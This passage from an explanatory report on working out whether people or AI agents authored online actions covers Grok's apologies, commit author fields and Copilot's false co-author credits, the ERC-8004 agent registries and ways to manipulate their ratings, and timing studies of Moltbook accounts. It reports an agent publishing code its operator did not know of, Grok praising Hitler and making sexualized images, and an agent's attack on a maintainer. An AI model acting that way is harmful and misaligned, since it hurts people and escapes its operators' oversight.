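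The @grok handle doesn't show who wrote a post, because xAI has also used it for its own announcements. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, the company's staff posted an apology there for its "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes a thread that gave the time of the faulty update, the 16 hours it was live and the instructions that had caused the problem. Soon afterwards, the same account told users in its chatbot voice that "we fixed a bug". Readers could not have told from the handle and the word "we" whether the staff or the model was speaking.

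Several January 2026 statements from xAI and X, or from people who work there, read very differently from the apology.

| Date | Source | What it contained | Whose statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | @grok, replying to a request for an apology | Regret for the image | A model's output, written to order |
| 2 January 2026 | @grok, replying to a user's complaint | "Urgently fixing" lapses | A model's output |
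| Early January | A member of xAI's technical staff | The team was "tightening" safeguards | An employee's |
| Early January | xAI's press address | "Legacy Media Lies" | An automatic reply that the company had set up |
| By 6 January | X's Safety account | X removes illegal content and suspends accounts | The platform's |
| 14 January | A company post on X | New measures against editing real people into revealing clothing | The company's |

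The employee's post, reported by KnowTechie, makes Techdirt's conclusion that there was "no evidence at all" of xAI seeing any failure somewhat too strong, although one engineer's post falls well short of a company apology. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a message from the Safety account that repeated Musk's warning that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. The message blamed users. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the post of 14 January, which announced a technical fix. None of these company statements expresses the regret that newspapers had attributed to Grok.

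X's terms of service might make the person who asked for the apology answerable for it, but a contract between X and its users can't establish who composed it. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) tells users that they are responsible for the content they create, including prompts and outputs. However, this change took effect only on 15 January 2026, two weeks after the apology. xAI also bears some of the blame for the confusion because it let a model write "we" from an account that its staff use for official news.

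Anyone who wants to quote a chatbot's post should open the original and read the message it answers. Second-hand accounts of that message are unreliable. The Daily Beast says the user demanded a "sincere apology", which doesn't match Techdirt's wording. "The @grok account, asked by a user to apologise, posted an apology" is accurate and makes clear that a reporter still has to ask xAI.

### The names on a commit

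Programmers record changes to code in commits, which are saved sets of changes with a short message, usually made with the program git. Each commit has an author field for whoever wrote the change and a committer field for whoever recorded it. The two can differ, for example when a project's maintainer applies a change that somebody else sent in. Git normally takes the name and email address for both fields from settings on the computer where it runs, and doesn't check that they belong to the person typing.

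GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, then compares the email address with those on its users' accounts and, if one matches, shows that user's name and picture beside the commit. According to GitHub's help pages, commits appear under the wrong user when the address in the git settings belongs to that user's account, and this link gives the user no access to the repository. Somebody who typed Ada Marlow's address into git could therefore make code appear under her name without her password. GitHub also records which account uploaded the commits, which is better evidence of control than either name field.

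GitHub matched some early Bitcoin commits to the wrong accounts. In *Misattributed authorship in commit log here on Github* (awemany, 2016), a contributor reported that GitHub was showing commits by the early developer sirius-m under the name of Greg Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer. Commits by Bitcoin's unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had appeared under a user called saracen, whose account was much newer than the commits. The old email addresses were malformed, and GitHub assigned each one to the first user who claimed it. Saracen had claimed Nakamoto's address. Maxwell had claimed sirius-m's while working out how this was possible, then reserved others so that nobody else could claim them.

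GitHub corrected the Nakamoto commits, but saracen later claimed the address again by the same method. saracen had told GitHub about the flaw and openly denied being the author when asked. The developers didn't resolve the problem until April 2017, when they gave the addresses to a dummy account. Git's own log had the right names throughout, and only GitHub's display was wrong. awemany posted archived copies of GitHub's pages so readers could see the errors after GitHub had fixed them.

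The third kind of name is in the commit message, where a line at the end that begins "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and email address, credits an additional author. Programmers adopted it for work done in pairs, and GitHub displays the co-author's picture next to the main author's. AI coding tools now use it too. The line is ordinary text, so anyone can add or delete it before making the commit.

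A signed commit is stronger evidence. The signature covers the files, the name fields and the message together, and GitHub marks the commit as verified when the signature matches a key that the user has registered. If people expect Marlow's commits to be signed and notice when one isn't, they would catch a stranger using her address. But an agent on a developer's computer may be able to sign with the developer's key. A signed commit can also contain a false co-author line, and the signature only shows that the line was there when somebody signed.

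### Copilot's false credits

In April 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began crediting Copilot, the AI coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, on commits that Copilot had not helped to write. The feature was added in version 1.110 in March, switched off by default. On 16 April, Microsoft employee Dmitriy Vasyura approved a colleague's change that switched it on for everyone who had not chosen a setting. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* found no release note or notice to users.

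One fault was that the new default credited Copilot for any AI involvement, however slight. In *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user reported getting the co-author line after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another after accepting a typo correction. The other fault was a bug in detecting AI use, which added the line when Copilot had done nothing, even for people who had turned off all of the editor's AI features.

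Users could not remove the line beforehand because the editor added it after they had finished the message, without showing them. One developer discarded Copilot's draft message, wrote a new one by hand and still found Copilot credited in the log. Another worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their employer had not approved. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its title from that worry.

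Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation" and said that some customers expected it. Microsoft restored the old default and corrected the detection, with the fix due in version 1.119. Windows Central also reports that testing caught the bug before release and Microsoft shipped it anyway. That claim fits poorly with an apology for too little checking and would make the company look considerably worse, so it needs support from Microsoft's own issue and test records before anyone repeats it as fact.

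The repair did not correct existing commits. A project at 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to remove a false Copilot credit from one commit. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and from the commit before it, so correcting one message changes the identifiers of all later commits. Many projects will probably leave false credits in place rather than do this.

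### AI work without an AI label

The opposite error occurs when an agent's work carries only a person's name. In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote 338 lines for a project called Gastown, uploaded them and opened a pull request (a proposal that a project accept a change). Gastown's maintainers merged it on 25 January 2026, and kody-w learned of it only weeks later, when somebody mentioned it.

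The agent ran on kody-w's computer, so git used kody-w's name and address. The pull request description included "Generated with Claude Code", but the author field and GitHub's list of contributors had only kody-w's name. A maintainer who judged the code partly by the contributor's record would have been relying on the record of somebody who had never seen the code. kody-w wants a standard "Generated-By" line, since "co-authored" implies that two parties worked together. The account doesn't include the instruction or schedule that started the session. An investigator would need to know this, because kody-w set up the agent and gave it the means to publish, despite writing none of the code.

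Claude Code normally adds a co-author line that names the model. VelvetShark's *TIL*, a guide updated in November 2026 that calls the AI's help "your little secret", shows that one setting removes both this line and the notice in pull requests. The setting doesn't change old commits. If a developer saves it in the project's shared files, it removes the labels for everyone who uses Claude Code on that project.

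OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, added no co-author line to its commits until February 2026, so they looked the same as a person's. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, OpenAI's programmers first tried inserting the line with a hook, a small script that git runs automatically at each commit. They then switched to an instruction in the prompt that tells the model to write the line itself in the commit message. The model usually does so, but nothing guarantees it. Users can also replace the line with any text, or remove it by leaving the setting empty. If a custom line names a particular model and the user switches to another, the line stays the same and credits the wrong model.

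The article recommends a hook for regulated firms that need a guaranteed audit trail. But the script it prints adds Codex's name to every commit. A firm that used it would label every Codex commit, but would also repeat VS Code's mistake by crediting Codex with all the others, including those that a person wrote alone.

GitHub's arrangement for its cloud-based Copilot agent is better. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot appears as the author, the person who assigned the task appears as co-author, and the commit message links to a log of the session. A reviewer can compare the commit with that log instead of trusting the name. This works because GitHub runs the agent and keeps the log itself. It would not help with an agent on somebody's own machine, or with an account such as MJ Rathbun's, where readers can't tell from the name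 alone who was running it.

### Counting AI-written code

Researchers and companies can easily count the commits that carry an AI label, and it is tempting to report the result as the amount of AI-written code. Let p be the true share of commits that AI mostly wrote, s the share of those that carry a label, and f the share of all other commits that carry one by mistake. The labelled share L is then

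L = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The count gives only L. To get p, a researcher also needs s, which falls when developers switch labels off, and f, which rose when VS Code changed its default.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 commits, AI mostly wrote 300. Developers turned off the label on 120 of these, leaving 180 labelled, and an editor wrongly labelled 90 of the other 700. The total is 270, which is close to 300 even though a third of the labelled commits are false positives and 120 AI-written commits are missing. If the editor's maker then fixes the bug, next month's count will drop to 180, and AI use will appear to have fallen sharply even though developers work the same way as before.

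Real counts have breaks of this kind. Codex's new label in February 2026 and VS Code's new default in April would both have raised the counts even if AI use hadn't increased. A researcher can mark these dates on a chart but can't easily remove the affected commits, because a commit doesn't normally record which editor made it.

Counting commits also gives a corrected variable name the same weight as kody-w's 338 lines. Counting lines of code would fix that, but a co-author label applies to the whole commit and doesn't show which lines the model wrote. A sounder method is to take a random sample of commits, with and without labels, and compare them with the tools' session logs to estimate s and f. Without such a sample, the accurate name for the figure is "commits with an AI label".

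## Looking up an agent in a registry

Some agents have entries in public registries, where an investigator can look up an identifier, an owner and a description. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registries, came into use on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Its entries contain more than an explorer tag or a co-author line, and the blockchain keeps a dated history of changes to them. However, whoever registered the agent supplies most of the details and may never have run it.

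De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote the first draft of *ERC-8004*, a standard meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other without earlier dealings. It provides for an identity registry that lists agents, a reputation registry that holds ratings of them, and a validation registry for independent checks of their work.

### The fields of an entry

Anyone can register an agent by sending a transaction to the identity registry, which is a contract on the blockchain. The contract creates an NFT, which is the registry entry, and gives it to the sender. Whoever holds the NFT owns the entry. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) describes one form of registration that takes no details, so an entry can exist without any agent behind it.

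| Field | What it contains | What supports it | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The blockchain, the registry's address and a number | The contract assigns the number | Stays the same |
| Owner | The address that holds the token | The blockchain's record of who holds it | Changes to the buyer's address |
| Payment wallet | An address for the agent's income | Initially the owner's address; any new wallet has to sign | The contract empties the field |
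| Link | The location of a description file | The owner's choice | Stays until the buyer changes it |
| Description file | Name, description and picture | Only the owner's word | The buyer can replace it |
| Declared services (in the same file) | Web addresses where others can reach the agent | Only the owner's word, unless the owner also proves control of the domain | The buyer can replace them |

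The contract checks a new payment wallet more strictly than anything in the description file. The owner has to submit a signature made with the new wallet's key, so they can't list a stranger's wallet without the stranger's cooperation. Like any signature, it doesn't show who used the key.

Sources differ on what the wallet is for. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the registry so far, treats it as the address where the agent receives payments. Quicknode describes it as the address the agent signs and acts with, and tells programmers to check an agent's signatures against it. If the wallet belongs to the running agent, a signature from it suggests that the agent's software acted. But if a company's accounts department uses it to collect income for fifty agents, a signature from it doesn't show which of them acted, or whether any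 did.

The first draft of ERC-8004 gave every entry a web domain. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a participant objected that a stranger could register a non-existent agent under the forum's own domain before the forum's owner did. The deployed contracts still let an entry's owner declare any web address. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, documentation for a copy of the contracts, the owner can prove control of a domain by placing a file on the website, but this check is optional. A stranger could therefore register "Lamp Shop Support" and list the lamp shop's real website as its service. The entry would look genuine to anyone who didn't check for the file. Domains are more central to the separate Agent Name Service.

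### When an entry changes hands

Ratings are attached to the identifier, so a buyer gets them along with the token. Quicknode gives the example of a company that takes over a deployed agent and wants to keep the agent's record. But the buyer can point the entry at a new file with a different name and services. If the lamp shop's contractor sold the support bot's entry to someone who runs a trading bot, the trading bot would start with ratings that customers had given for answers about lamps.

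The contract clears the payment wallet field at each transfer, and the field stays empty until the buyer authorises a wallet. This stops the seller's wallet from still being listed as the agent's, but people who look only at the score get no warning.

The blockchain keeps every earlier link, so an investigator can reconstruct what the entry contained on a given day. If an old link points to a file on an ordinary web server, however, that file may have changed. Files on IPFS, a storage network that derives a file's address from its contents, can't change without getting a new address. Many owners put the whole file inside the link itself, so the blockchain preserves the old text too. Xiong and colleagues found this in 81% of entries on BNB Smart Chain (BSC).

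An entry's transfer history may not show every sale. Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, a related proposal, would bind an agent's entry to another NFT, such as a character in a collection. Whoever owned the character would control the entry, so selling the character would transfer control without changing the entry's own ownership record. An investigator would also have to check the other NFT's history.

### Registered agents and working agents

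Xiong and colleagues collected every event from the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch until 13 May 2026, and downloaded the linked files. They counted 173,473 registrations, of which 32,343 were on Ethereum, 90,145 on BSC and 50,985 on Base. Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one declared service.

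The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but its analysis counts services that the file declares, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be lower still. The test for a valid file is strict in one respect, because one field must exactly match the text in the standard. Including services declared in files that failed this test raised the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

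On Ethereum and Base, 53% and 37% of entries had no link to a file. On BSC, 83.3% had a valid file, but few of the files listed a service. The 98,702 agents with a usable description shared only 14,530 distinct texts, and the 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of these agents. An investigator who tried to identify an agent from its description could easily get thousands of matches.

Much of the registration was done in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half the total. Xiong and colleagues then tried to identify who owned the 50 addresses on each chain that received the most new entries.

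An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries on Base, about one in seven of all those on the chain, and transferred 6,909 of them to distinct addresses. Execution Market's registration account transferred 125 of its 194 entries, to 40 addresses. Someone who read only the registration records would conclude that Nookplot had nearly 7,000 agents, when it may only have registered them for others. Bankr's automatic wallets cause the same problem, because the service that set up the account appears where a reader might expect its user.

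The current owner may not be the operator either. Olas, another project, kept 605 entries in a shared contract and linked each to a different service. UniAgent held 1,243 entries the same way to connect agents with assets. In these cases the token never moved, but its owner is a platform's contract, and the registry doesn't show who runs each service.

The platforms' names also need checking. Xiong and colleagues took labels from official address lists or verified contracts where they could, and left addresses unlabelled when the evidence was too thin. Two of the largest recipients, with 2,500 entries on Ethereum and 3,200 on BSC, therefore have no name. They found connections to Purrfect/Pieverse, Dexter and Seedstr through metadata and web domains, but caution that these "do not establish address control". An owner can type any project's name or domain into an entry. The text may well be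 true, but it doesn't show that the project holds the key to the owner's address. An investigator can check the claim in the same way as an explorer tag.

### Other counts of the same registry

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined the first 10,000 registry entries on Ethereum, which 394 owner addresses held at the time of the study. The entries were all registered within 7.7 hours on launch day. Only 2,144 had a link, and Liu could retrieve and read just 72 of the linked files. Using the same data, *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found 67 agents with declared services and only 19 that also had ratings and registrations on other chains.

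Liu's 72 readable files amount to 0.7% of entries, while Xiong and colleagues found valid files for 29.3% of entries on Ethereum. Both figures could be right, because Liu's sample contains only launch-day registrations. Many people were probably reserving low numbers or trying out the system that day, and later registrants seem to have filled in more.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum study by OB-David, covers the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026. It classed about 95% of roughly 34,000 agents as inactive and found that about 95% had no clients, the addresses that leave ratings. The share without clients closely matches the data of Xiong and colleagues, in which 1,559 of the 32,343 Ethereum entries (4.8%) have ratings. The two studies agree less well on bulk registration. OB-David counted 20,678 bulk-registered entries, about 5,000 more than Xiong and colleagues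 had four weeks earlier, but the registry had grown by fewer than 2,000 entries in that time, so the studies must define a batch differently.

These data don't justify calling an agent "inactive". As one reply to OB-David pointed out, agents may do most of their work off the blockchain, where none of these studies could detect it. An agent with hundreds of satisfied customers but no ratings would look the same as an abandoned one.

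The registry has kept growing. An updated version of Shen, Zhang and colleagues' *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 chains by 1 September 2026. That total is the number of tokens people created. Without a breakdown like the one for May, it is a poor estimate of how many agents are running, just as Moltbook's membership was a poor estimate of how many people were behind it.

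### Who can rate an agent

Any address can rate an agent, except those of its owner and approved operators. The rater doesn't have to show that they have used the agent. An owner can get around the restriction by sending a little money to a new address and rating from there. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a rating at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base.

Ratings don't have a fixed scale. The contract accepts negative numbers and numbers with up to 38 zeros, because the standard's designers wanted the same field to hold percentages, response times and revenue. On Base, 764 values exceeded 100, and 730 of these had the tag "revenues". An average that combines a satisfaction score of 95 with revenue of $1,600 has no useful meaning. Filtering by tag only partly helps. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people apparently scored out of 5 and others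 out of 100, so a 4 could be a very good score or a very bad one.

The wide range also makes a plain average easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m. Their total is n × m, and one more rating, v, makes the mean (n × m + v) / (n + 1). To bring the mean to a chosen target t, an attacker sets this equal to t and solves for v:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 90, an attacker can lower its mean to 50 with a single rating of 21 × 50 − 20 × 90 = 1,050 − 1,800 = −750, which costs about a quarter of a cent to submit on Base. Additional honest ratings don't prevent this, because the attacker can submit a more negative rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its mean to zero.

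Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. One rating of 0 would lower the 20-rating agent's mean only to 85.7, but 16 zeros would lower it to 50 and cost the attacker about 4 cents on Base. One address could submit them all because the contract doesn't limit repeat ratings, and Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median is less sensitive to extreme values, but adding 21 zeros to 20 honest ratings would still bring it to 0, for about 6 cents.

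Few agents have 20 or more ratings. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

### Coordinated reviewers

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that might belong to one party by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewing address. They flagged addresses whose funding led back to the same source, which were 90.6% of reviewers on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC (about 45 of 76). Removing the ratings from these addresses left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no ratings, compared with 77.9% on BSC and 15.8% on Ethereum.

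Shared funding suggests a single controller but doesn't prove it. The researchers excluded contracts as funders, but an exchange may also pay out from an ordinary address, so customers who don't know each other could share a first funder. The addresses' behavior is often more convincing evidence. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses never made another transaction.

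Coordination doesn't always mean fraud either. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of the ratings on that chain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, which is an unlikely score to choose if the aim was to make an agent look excellent. The ratings could be automated tests or an attempt to make the registry look busy. Liu found a similar concentration in the launch-day sample, where one address supplied 65.8% of the ratings, but says the screening data isn't a judgement on whether anyone acted maliciously.

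A score is therefore of little use for attribution. A high average doesn't make it less likely that an agent did something harmful, and a single stranger may be responsible for a low one. The funding records may be more useful, because they can lead to whoever paid for the reviewing addresses.

### The standard's defences

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an official draft of the standard, states that fake reviewers can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and that other parties are expected to build systems for judging reviewers. The deployed contract calculates an average only after the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include. Callers can also filter by tag or leave the scoring to an outside service. For riskier work, the standard provides the validation registry, where an independent party could repeat a job or check a cryptographic proof.

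Xiong and colleagues answer that these defences don't yet close the gaps. The expected systems for judging reviewers had not appeared. Outside services have to start from the same ratings, and on each chain 98.7% to 100% of these ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. The validation registry was not live on any of the three main networks during the study. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry as available only on test networks in April, while the registry's designers worked on the checks for protected hardware.

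The criticism holds for anyone who reads the raw average, but it is too harsh for a user who already knows some reliable reviewers. If the lamp shop's owner averages only the ratings from three firms she trusts, a stranger's −750 has no effect. A newcomer has no such list, and the registry publishes the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, so a careless programmer can paste in all of them and meet the contract's requirement without filtering anyone out.

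The official draft, unlike the deployed version, required an agent's owner or operator to sign an authorisation before a client could rate the agent. This would have stopped the −750 rating from a stranger, but it would also have let owners and operators choose who could rate their agents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task, and limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder. Requiring payment would make fake ratings more expensive, though an operator could pay its own agent from another address and get most of the money back. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if a dispute goes against them. *AgentValve* (2026) focuses instead on how much a buyer could lose. It warns that a buyer's agent relying on a global score can put any amount at risk, and proposes payment limits that fake identities can't raise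 by vouching for each other.

### Using an entry in an attribution

Suppose a harmful payment came from an address listed in the registry as an agent's payment wallet. The investigator should read the entry as it stood when the payment occurred, since the owner, wallet and file may have changed afterwards. If the wallet was added by signature, that is good evidence that someone with its key agreed to link it to that entry. The signature doesn't establish that the agent's software sent the payment, that a model chose to send it, or who was operating the agent. Mafrur and Khusumanegara make a similar point about transfers of registry entries, which people, scripts or marketplaces may have started.

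Payments to an agent can be just as hard to trace. Several agents may list the same wallet, so a payment to it doesn't show which one earned the money. Other payments pass through an account that holds the money until the work is done. Of 669 ratings on Base that referenced a payment, 668 led to the same holding account. Xiong and colleagues count a payment as clearly belonging to one agent only when it goes directly to a wallet that no other agent listed at the time.

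A missing entry means little because registration is voluntary. The contractor could run the lamp shop's bot for years without registering it, and a stranger could register it at any time.

A registry entry is most useful for finding the next party to ask. Its transfer history may lead to a platform such as Nookplot, which could have sign-up records for the address that received the token. A declared service may lead to a domain and a hosting company with logs of what the agent did. If the token's owner has completed the domain check, the hosting company is a sensible place to start. Otherwise, the investigator first has to find out whether the domain's owner knows of the agent.

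## Judging whether a person or a model acted

An investigator who knows who operates an account may still not know whether a person or a model wrote a particular post. Researchers tried to determine this for thousands of accounts on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, tried to determine it for one account that had attacked him by name.

### Moltbook's owners and its leaked keys

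Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where agents post and comment. To join, an agent sent one request to the site's API, and a person then confirmed the registration by email and with a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). Moltbook soon had 1.5 million registered agents, and headlines described agents that claimed to be conscious and had founded a religion.

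Researchers at the security company Wiz examined the site on 31 January. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they found a database key within minutes in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally harmless because database rules limit what it can open, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Anyone with the key could read the whole database, which listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each.

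Neither figure is a count of people. Anyone could register agents in an automated loop, so a few owners may have had most of them. Each owner was an X account, and one person could have several. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, examined 18,651 of these accounts and found that 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that people had opened many of them just to own agents. Most registered agents also seem to have done nothing in public. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March, although its data lacked about a fifth of the comments.

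The database also contained every agent's API key, which would let a stranger post as that agent. Wiz could still change existing posts after Moltbook's first repair, and rewrote one to prove it. Moltbook closed the last of these holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. For anything posted before then, an investigator can't fully trust the agent's name or the stored text. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault, so others may have too.

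Operators could post as their own agents without the leak or a model, by sending text straight to Moltbook with the agent's key. Moltbook had a puzzle meant to keep people out, but 10a Labs found that a person could solve it by hand or have a model solve it, and then post by script. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", a line that Fortune repeated. The ownership records are good evidence of fleets, but they don't show how much the owners did after registering their agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* states that its data can't distinguish autonomous accounts from ones that people directed or operated.

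### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li thought that timing could distinguish them. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post at fairly even intervals. An operator who tells it to post right now disturbs the pattern. The method has four steps:

1. Put an account's posts in order of time, leaving out comments, since an agent may comment whenever another account mentions it.
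2. Drop accounts with fewer than five posts. Five posts give four gaps.
3. Calculate the gaps in hours and discard any shorter than one second as duplicates.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation (CoV).

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their mean. Suppose an account's gaps are 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4 hours, and the differences from it are 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0. The average of their squares is 0.02, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.14 hours. The CoV is therefore 0.14 / 4, or about 0.04.

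A second account has gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the squared differences from the mean are 12.25, 12.25, 9 and 100. Their average is about 33.4, so the standard deviation is about 5.8 and the CoV is about 1.4. Another common formula for the standard deviation divides the sum of the squares by three instead of four, which raises this CoV to about 1.7. With so few gaps, the choice of formula can move a borderline account into a different category.

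Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts between 27 January and 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts, or 17.6%, had enough posts to be classified.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The last group is a majority of the accounts Li could classify but less than a tenth of all accounts in the data. The percentages count accounts, so they don't measure what share of the posts people influenced.

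A post can be "human-influenced" without being human-written. An operator might type "post something about your day" at an odd hour, which would make the account look irregular even though the model wrote every word. Li's method would class an account as autonomous if its operator wrote a week of posts by hand and had a program publish one every four hours.

Moltbook also influenced what agents wrote. Many posts referred to "my human", a phrase Li found in the site's instructions, which suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server at each visit and followed it. When Moltbook changed the checklist, behaviour across the site changed quickly, but advice that wasn't on the checklist had little effect. An investigator who finds a strange post should therefore read that day's checklist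 before attributing the idea to the model or the operator.

### The shutdown as a check on the method

With no posts whose true origin was known, Li tested the timing method by comparing timing with the posts' content, such as advertising or phrases that suggest an assigned task, and with the owners' X accounts. Neither signal was significantly associated with timing, and both associations measured 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, since an operator can have an agent advertise on a regular schedule. But neither signal supports the timing method, and Li accepts that the main validation has to come from elsewhere.

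After a leak, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's key, so operators had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts run by people came back first, as one would expect if the timing method works.

The dates don't fit this account well. Li's start and end times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Wiz first contacted Moltbook four hours after that start time and edited a live post later that night. Li's own figures include 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, so it is unclear when the site was closed.

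Li also gives the opposite account in a separate analysis, where the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li attributes this rise to scheduled agents resuming before their operators did. But if every key had been reset, those agents could not have resumed without their operators either.

The test may also be partly circular, because a shutdown makes timing irregular. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, its CoV after ten gaps is 0. One further gap of 68 hours raises it to about 1.9, and a gap of 44 hours instead would raise it to 1.5. Li's steps remove gaps shorter than a second but not this long one. So an account that posted before the shutdown and soon after it could count as human-influenced because of the shutdown alone.

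The paper's best-known claim, that no viral topic began with a clearly autonomous account, is also weaker than it sounds. Li traced six topics, including claims of consciousness and the religion, but could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. Since 84.7% of classified accounts were outside the regular group, four accounts chosen at random would all be outside it about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li adds that the topics became rarer after the restart, when posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total. This may be because operators stopped asking for them or because the topics lost their novelty.

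Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain. The basic idea is still useful, but the 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of Moltbook activity that people were behind.

### Automated accounts with irregular timing

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the half hour, day and night, for a week. She argues that irregular timing can't establish that a person is posting, because an agent's timing can be irregular too. An agent may respond to a mention, retry after the site refuses a request, or wake up and decide not to post. Its operator may close the laptop or run out of credit with the model provider.

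Simple invented schedules show how large these effects can be. A program does all the posting in each one.

| Automated schedule | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Every four hours without a break | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every half hour and posts at random one time in eight | About 0.94 | Ambiguous |
| Every hour from 9:00 to 16:00, then the laptop is off until morning | About 1.8 | Human-influenced |

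In the third schedule, each day has seven gaps of one hour and one of 17 hours. The mean gap is 3 hours and the standard deviation is about 5.3 hours. A person influenced the timing by closing a laptop but had no part in what the agent wrote.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook, scheduled to wake every 20 minutes for a week. That would be 504 sessions per agent, but each had only about 400. Some sessions hit server or API limits, and the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different pace. Someone who saw only the resulting gaps might suspect that a person had prompted the posts.

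The share of accounts flagged as human-influenced also depends heavily on the sample and the method. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's threshold to its own sample and flagged 20.1% of the agents, compared with Li's 54.8%. A second method, which required at least three of four warning signs in an account's timing, flagged 8.8% of the same sample. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which borrows Li's measure to study online markets, describes regular timing with the more careful term "automation-consistent behavior", which an attribution could sensibly adopt.

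### Comments too fast to type

Very short gaps between comments are stronger evidence of software than regular gaps. Lewis studied an agent called eudaemon_0, which published 6,224 comments in eleven days, about 19% of them less than a second after the previous one. In one pair, comments of 704 and 763 characters arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, so nobody typed them into a web page one after the other.

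Lewis says that such patterns rule out "human puppeteering". Li found similar speeds and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Four accounts had produced 131,399 comments, about a third of those Li had collected by then, and had posted almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li calls this a bot farm and at first attributes it to one human controller. But the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li then allows that several operators may have been involved.

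Both can be right that software submitted the comments. The speed of the comments doesn't show whether an agent chose to write them or a person collected text from a model and had a script send it in batches. Lewis has better evidence about eudaemon_0 from the content of its posts. When another account claimed to have merged with it, eudaemon_0 posted a specific denial six minutes later. A script with prepared text could hardly have done that, though an operator who was watching could have prompted the denial.

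### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

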